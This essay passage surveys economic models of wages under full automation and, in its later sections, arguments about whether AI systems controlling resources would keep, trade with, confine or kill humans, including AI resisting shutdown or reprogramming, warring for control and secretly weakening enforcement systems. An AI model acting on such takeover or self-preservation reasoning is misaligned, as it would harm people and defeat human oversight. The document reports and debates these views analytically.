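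If a bottleneck job were left entirely to people, their limited number would hold back the whole economy, and the job would become so valuable that firms would use compute for it. AI therefore ends up doing all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade, which requires only one side to specialise, although many people remember it as requiring both. A much larger trading partner can produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

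Once AI is doing a job, an hour of human work on it is worth the compute it saves. People earn the most by choosing the job they can do that takes AI the most compute. Their wage is then the price of compute multiplied by the amount needed to replace them. People who do supplementary work that firms haven't automated earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate their work too. These jobs may last, but their wages can't keep rising.

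Suppose AI always needs 100 units of compute to do a day of a worker's job. The worker earns $200 a day at first and needs $30 a day to live on, both adjusted for inflation.

| Price of a unit of compute | Cost of using AI for the day | Worker's wage |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $400 | $200 |
| $2.00 | $200 | $200 |
| $1.00 | $100 | $100 |
| $0.50 | $50 | $50 |
| $0.20 | $20 | $20 |

At $4 a unit, AI is too expensive to affect the wage. Below $2, the wage falls in proportion to the price of compute, and at 20 cents the wage no longer covers upkeep. But in Restrepo's model the price of compute, measured in the goods it can buy, eventually stops falling, so whether the wage still covers upkeep depends on where that price settles.

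### Why average wages could rise while labour's share vanishes

The price stops falling because compute produces the goods people buy, so goods and compute get cheaper together. Suppose an economy produces only boxes of groceries. Each box takes one worker a day to pack and another worker a day to deliver. Without AI, 100 workers produce 50 boxes a day, and each earns half a box.

Now suppose AI can pack a box with one unit of compute and deliver it with four, so it needs five units to do both. A worker who delivers a box saves four units, enough for AI to produce four-fifths of another box. Once there is plenty of compute, all the workers deliver boxes, and each earns four-fifths of a box a day, which is more than before.

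| Units of compute | Boxes produced a day | Boxes paid in wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 600 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 3,600 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |

The labour share approaches zero because total output keeps growing while wages stay the same. By Restrepo's figures, the share could become tiny. All human brains together can perform at most about 10^28 operations a second. The world's computers can now perform about 10^21, but he cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10^54.

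Making AI ten times more efficient at both packing and delivery would not lower the wage in this example. A worker would save 0.4 units of compute, but producing a whole box would take only 0.5, so the worker would still earn four-fifths of a box. If AI improved only at delivery, until each job took one unit of compute, the wage would fall to half a box. It could not fall further, because two workers can always produce a box without AI.

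Restrepo makes the same argument for a whole economy. Workers could set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they did before, so in a competitive market they must earn at least as much, on average, outside the zone as they would inside it. Some individuals could still lose a lot, particularly if AI needs little compute to do the only work they know.

The guarantee is also relative to wages in an economy with no compute, rather than to today's wages. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout the transition if a shortage of compute is what delays automation. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better AI, total wages may drop suddenly along the way. In that case, a worker's pay always drops when AI becomes able to do the last job they can do, because their skill is no longer scarce.

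All of this assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Suppose each box of groceries also needs a plot of land, and there are only 1,000 plots. Once AI and people can produce 1,000 boxes a day, more work adds nothing, so wages fall to zero and the landowners receive everything. Two workers who left to produce their own box would need to rent a plot, and the landowner could charge them almost the whole box. Real farms can get more food from the same land by using more of other inputs, so wages would fall more gradually.

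Restrepo acknowledges that his argument would fail if resources were scarce. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because wages and rents together would still rise. He writes that people own the land too, so the rents would also go to them. This is reassuring about the average person, but people who own no land would receive none of that rent and could still be worse off if wages fell.

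### What the discussants doubted

In *Discussion*, their formal response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also question the assumption about scarce inputs, because materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if AI can do all human work. Restrepo's results would require AI to find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as labour.

The discussants also consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Machines already do much of the work, so workers could gain from automation as a whole and still lose from the last part of it. They cite Autor and Thompson, who found that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. The discussants add that owners of AI companies might gain so much political power that people no longer received what their work was worth.

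Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, which Thompson and colleagues think hides much of what matters. The performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors rose by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If compute stopped getting cheaper, people could remain the cheaper option in many jobs. A 2024 analysis by Svanberg and colleagues found that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would make economic sense for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

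If this objection is right, workers benefit, because the limit on their wages stays high while compute is expensive. So far, though, companies have expanded AI computing capacity very quickly by buying more chips.

The limit could also fall at different times for different kinds of work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks need far more compute than mental ones. The labour share then stays near one half for a long time after AI has taken over mental work, and reaches zero by year 100. The order is plausible, given how few physical tasks robots can yet do cheaply. The dates are unreliable, because the calculation starts with 10^22 operations a year for the whole world, which computers with the capacity Restrepo cites could perform in ten seconds.

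### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens before machines can do everything. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Machines can do only the simpler tasks at first, then increasingly hard ones.

Suppose production requires 100 tasks in equal amounts, and the economy has 90 machines and 10 workers. A machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, there are 1.8 machines for each of those tasks but only one worker for every five of the others. The shortage of workers limits production, so wages are high.

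When machines can do 80 tasks, the 10 workers have only 20 left to cover, and the economy produces more. When machines can do 90, there is one machine or one worker for each task, and people are no longer scarcer than machines. Beyond that point, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only what a machine earns, even if there are still tasks that only people can do.

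If the economy had 180 machines, people would remain scarce until machines could do about 95 of the tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. Investment adds machines, which raises wages as long as only people can do the remaining tasks, but automation reduces the number of those tasks. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent.

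They also simulate how wages might change over time, using values chosen to match the current division of income between workers and capital.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
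| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay at their new low level. With the values Korinek and Suh use, that level is about 36 percent of the starting wage. Most workers in rich countries could subsist on that, though many couldn't pay their current rent.

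The 36 percent figure is not a reliable forecast. Korinek himself later explained, with Trammell, that the same economic data fit other versions of the equation, which can put the final wage at any level. They consider the early rise in wages robust, but whether wages then fall depends on how the transition happens.

Scarce resources make wages do worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, people are no longer scarcer than machines, although some tasks still need a person. But if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything.

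*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models what the early part of this path might look like, but only to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

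This model leaves out full automation and rapid progress in robotics. Even if wages rose for most people over the next few years, they could still collapse later, as in Korinek and Suh's model, so the rise would be little evidence of what happens when AI can do the remaining work.

### The case for wages below subsistence

The most pessimistic forecast is Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for Epoch AI. It treats AI systems as an enormous addition to the labour force. If the number of workers grows much faster than the supply of factories, roads and railways, each additional worker produces less, and wages fall.

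People and AI can build more factories but not more land. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations shared limited farmland, which kept wages near subsistence. New technology later raised productivity faster than population grew. Barnett thinks AI-driven invention could do the same for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding more AI workers will push wages down again.

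If all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the population shrinks and labour becomes scarce. AI workers remove this limit because their numbers can keep growing as long as their work covers the cost of running them, which could be much less than the cost of keeping a person alive. Horses had the same problem with tractors, which replaced the farm power lost as the number of horses fell.

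In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These were personal judgements informed by the argument, not calculated from a model. His 20-year estimate allowed for regulation, customers who prefer human workers, and technological progress that makes human labour more productive.

Barnett was forecasting wages, and he expected people to live on other income if wages collapsed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil repeated that argument in *Life after work* (October 2025) and predicted that full automation would probably make most people much better off. They published it through Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and so has an interest in that conclusion.

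### What decides between the models

A simple version of Barnett's equation shows how much scarce resources affect wages. Suppose labour, including AI, and capital both grow by a factor of s, while land and other fixed resources stay the same and technology does not improve. If the fixed resources always receive a share c of income, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c). The table shows the resulting wage as a percentage of its starting level.

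| Growth in labour and capital | Fixed resources receive 5% of income | Fixed resources receive 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 71% | 25% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 6% |
| 1 billion times | 35% | 2% |

Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources currently receive less than 5 percent of income, and that this share has not noticeably increased. They also note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. If the share stayed at 5 percent, a thousandfold increase in the economy's labour and capital would lower wages by only 29 percent. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would make up for that in about 35 years. Scarce land and energy are therefore a weak reason to expect wages below subsistence by 2045. Barnett's shorter forecast makes more sense if AI workers multiply much faster than the factories and infrastructure they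 need.

The share could rise, though. If nothing can replace a resource, its owners receive a growing share of income as it becomes scarcer, like the landowners in the grocery example. Whether AI can find substitutes for scarce resources may matter more than the share of income their owners receive now.

Wages also depend on which machines investors buy. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where investors can buy robots that work alone or equipment that workers use. If robots become more profitable, investors buy less equipment for workers, so each worker produces less. Suppose equipment owners receive a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people. In their model, wages would then halve if robots became four times as productive. In that case, human productivity would have to grow more than half as fast as robot productivity for wages to rise.

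This can happen even if land is plentiful. It also weakens the no-AGI zone argument, because workers in the zone would need tools and would have to compete with robots for the money to buy them, whereas people in Restrepo's model can produce without tools.

Finally, if AI's owners want the land and energy that people need, wages could fall while the cost of living rises. Smith proposes limits on data centres to prevent this. A similar limit would also help in Barnett's model, although people would give up some of the wealth that more AI could create.

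### Which assumptions fit the horse record

There was no lasting shortage of tractors like the shortage of compute that Smith describes. Manufacturers could build more tractors whenever farmers would pay for them, and the tractors also improved. In this respect, the history of horses looks more like the models of Restrepo and Barnett, where the supply of machines keeps growing.

The history of working horses also fits the rise and fall of wages in Korinek and Suh's model, since demand for horses grew while there were still tasks engines couldn't do and fell once engines could do those too. But the national decline was much slower than the collapses in the model's AGI scenarios.

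Farmers also moved their investment from horses to tractors, much as investors in Trammell and Korinek's model buy robots instead of equipment for people. The history of horses fits Barnett's argument about fixed resources least well, because tractors freed land used to grow feed instead of competing for it. It therefore shows that work can become worth less than the worker's upkeep without a growing shortage of land, but it gives no example of machines driving up the price of food.

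AI could compete more directly in this way, because data centres and people both need energy and land. But most people can work without a driver, and drivers' rising wages were one reason horses were replaced.

People could also try to set up Restrepo's no-AGI zone, whereas horses could never have set up a no-tractor zone themselves. The closest thing to one is an Amish community, where horses still work, but even the Amish need land to farm.

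## Whether AI systems in control of resources would keep humans for their labour

A farmer controlled the land that fed his horses, so he could decide to use it for something else. AI systems that controlled the world's land, energy and materials could likewise decide to stop using them to support people. They might keep people because human work was worth more than the resources needed to support them, or for reasons unrelated to work.

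### The case for employing people

Even an extremely capable AI would have opportunity costs, so it could gain by leaving some jobs to people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin present this as the usual reply to the claim that people will be like ants to an advanced AI.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect people to remain better than AI at some valuable activities for a while, and to keep a comparative advantage in others after that. They therefore think people and AI could gain from trade for much longer than many people expect. In one of their examples, people give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer cure. But that trade depends on people owning the computing power, and an AI that already controlled the computers would not need to trade for it.

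### What an owner gains by taking instead of trading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage. His 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives an example in which trade saves the more productive of two countries one of its 26 hours of labour and saves the other country five of its 50. But he objects that the arithmetic assumes both countries' workers will continue to exist. Horses could still end up in glue factories, he argues, because it is "not always profitable to pay horses enough hay" to live on.

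*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example that shows how much an AI might gain by taking a person's resources instead of trading. The person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, they get both hamburgers for the energy they would have needed to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. If the AI instead took the 10,000 joules the person used to make the video, it could make 500 videos.

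Both gain, but the AI gains only 10 joules. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Even a free video from the person would save the AI only 20 joules, so it would still do far better by taking the energy. The farmer's rule for keeping a horse leads to the same conclusion, with energy in place of dollars.

These numbers are invented, and the answer would change if the AI needed more than 10,000 joules to make a video. The objection therefore depends on AI using whatever is scarce better than people do. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could produce more than a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) from the same amount of sunlight.

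In some jobs, adding a person might even reduce output. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of chess, where a person working with an AI plays worse than the AI alone. Comparative advantage doesn't help a worker in such a job, though the same person might still be useful elsewhere.

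Ricardo's trading countries could also refuse to trade, a choice horses lacked. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that England and Portugal trade only if each does at least as well as it would alone, so each must be free to refuse. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, he would still do best by giving each country the work in which it had a comparative advantage. But he could keep all the gains, and the Portuguese could no longer choose to support themselves. Horses were always in the position of the conquered Portuguese, since they never agreed to work for their owners and couldn't leave.

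Yudkowsky disputes the hope that AI would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more energy and material. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, which he compares to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he wouldn't necessarily give it to a stranger. Even if he valued a biscuit at more than $77, the stranger couldn't sell it to him for that much if the same biscuit was cheaper elsewhere. Tractors limited the price of a horse's work in the same way.

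In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it could turn the material in their bodies into a better trading partner. The South Dakota farmer faced a milder version of this choice, since the feed for eight horses could have supported four cows and their young.

Even if AI systems found people worth keeping for their labour, those people might not live well. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, compares them to hens. People keep huge numbers of hens because they have no cheaper way to make eggs, but the conditions are often miserable because that gets the most eggs for the money. Farmers have also bred hens to lay faster and meat chickens to grow so large that some can't walk. An AI that kept people only for their output would have similar reasons to confine them and control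 who had children.

The history of horses supports the economic part of this argument, since owners stopped keeping animals whose work no longer covered their upkeep. But farmers had complete control over their horses, and most farmers farmed for a living. The history of horses doesn't show whether AI systems will have that much power over people, or what goals those systems will have.

### Why people don't trade with ants

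Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the comparison between people and ants is misleading. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) lists many jobs that ants could do for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, protecting crops from other insects and checking walls for leaks. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace guesses that a colony might accept $5 a day to clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour.

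Grace argues that the reason people don't hire ants is that they can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. AI systems and people will be able to communicate, so they could make deals that people and ants can't. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take the AI fewer resources than removing them by force.

Horses, however, understood commands well enough to pull ploughs for centuries, and they lost their work anyway. Communication makes trade possible, but the work must also be worth its cost. Ants would be worth hiring because they could do some things more cheaply than people can, and Grace concedes that people may eventually have no such advantage over AI. Her argument is more convincing for the years before that happens. AI could become very powerful while still doing some jobs badly, and people might keep those jobs for a while.

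### How much resistance would protect people

If AI systems tried to seize people's property, people could fight back and do serious damage. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, pointed out in an interview on the podcast AXRP (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026) that insurgents often do this to much stronger opponents. The host, Daniel Filan, added that people would have more to destroy as AI systems accumulated valuable property, though the systems might also be much better at protecting it.

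Suppose people's land and energy would be worth $100 billion a year to an AI, while trading with people would earn it $20 billion a year. Taking the resources would start a war that destroyed $500 billion of the AI's property. The AI would gain $80 billion a year more from taking them than from trading, so it would recover the loss in a little over six years, ignoring interest. The threat of such a loss might deter an impatient AI, but probably not one that planned decades ahead.

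A serious chance of defeat would protect people better. If the AI had only a 15 percent chance of winning and would gain nothing by losing, seizure would be worth $15 billion a year on average, less than it would get from trade, even before counting the damage. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that would let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might prefer a certain $20 billion a year to a 50 percent chance of $100 billion.

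Salib and Goldstein think that current law makes a fight between people and AI systems more likely. AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and a company has good reason to shut down or reprogram one whose goals differ from its own, which gives the AI reason to resist. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI could then make billions of small deals, and the expected gains from future deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

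The proposal is sensible for a period when AI still needs things from people and could lose a fight. It is less reassuring for later, because the income from seized resources would also build up over the years. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would not remove every risk of catastrophic conflict.

People's ability to resist can also give an AI a reason to attack them. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might rival it, so the first would be safer without them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares below the essay, thought this was a minor consideration for a very powerful AI. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, human resistance matters most while AI systems are still fighting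 for control, both as a deterrent and as a reason to kill people.

### Would AI systems protect human property?

People might not need to work at all if AI systems respected human property. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, imagines people living on rents and dividends after their labour has become worthless, much like Leontief's horses with stocks and bonds. He thinks AI systems with property of their own would leave human property alone, because an AI that saw others rob people would worry that it might be robbed next.

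He compares people to Alaskans, whose combined property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all, but then no American would feel safe investing in anything. Russia's Bolsheviks seized most private industry after 1917, and industrial output fell by 80 percent. A civil war was also under way, so it is unclear how much of the fall the seizures caused.

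Filan suggested that AI systems could adopt a rule of taking property only from those who produced nothing, which would leave productive AI systems safe. Assadi replied that newer models would eventually make every AI obsolete. Any AI that hoped to keep its savings would therefore have reason to oppose the rule, unless it expected upgrades to keep it useful.

The systems might also exclude people because they are human. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the book's supplement, observes that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hens' eggs. Likewise, when a farmer sold his horse for meat, his neighbours didn't worry about losing their land. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, and so build trust among themselves that doesn't extend to people.

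Assadi doubts that they could coordinate so well, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the networks themselves. If several AI systems jointly built another to enforce their agreements, one of them could secretly give it a weakness to exploit later. But he accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes dominant, and that people would be in more danger if a powerful society of AI systems appeared suddenly. He estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI improves itself quickly enough to cause such a jump without new hardware.

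His historical example of sudden contact is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the islanders and moved the survivors to a penal colony. The colonists and islanders shared no legal system. People and AI probably would share one, at least at first, and people would already own most property. Horses never owned property, so their history can't show how much property rights would protect people.

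### Keeping people out of attachment

Many American horses outlived their usefulness because their owners were fond of them. Soares accepts this and says an AI that cared about people, and enjoyed having them around, wouldn't kill them, but he doubts that anyone yet knows how to build one. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, who has written a working paper on horses and AI, points out that Americans weren't fond enough of horses to keep using vast amounts of land to feed them.

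At one time, that land made up about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. For an AI with access to the rest of the solar system, keeping people could take a far smaller share of the available resources. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together use about 800 gigawatts, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth, though growing food takes much more.

Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on honouring gods they don't believe in. He therefore argued that even a very slight concern for people could decide whether they survive.

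Keeping people alive would take a larger share of AI systems' resources while those systems were still confined to the Earth and needed the same land and power as people. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AI systems, in which one system might gain an advantage by moving a few days faster or taking resources from people.

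Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slight concern would have to be of the right kind. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suggest that an AI might preserve people but alter them to suit its tastes, just as many nature lovers would get rid of parasites if they could. People's attachment to horses was similarly selective. An owner's affection might keep an old mule alive, but it rarely led him to breed another, and the horses people kept breeding were mostly for riding and racing. An AI could likewise care for the people already alive but not let them have children, or keep a population of humans bred to its liking.
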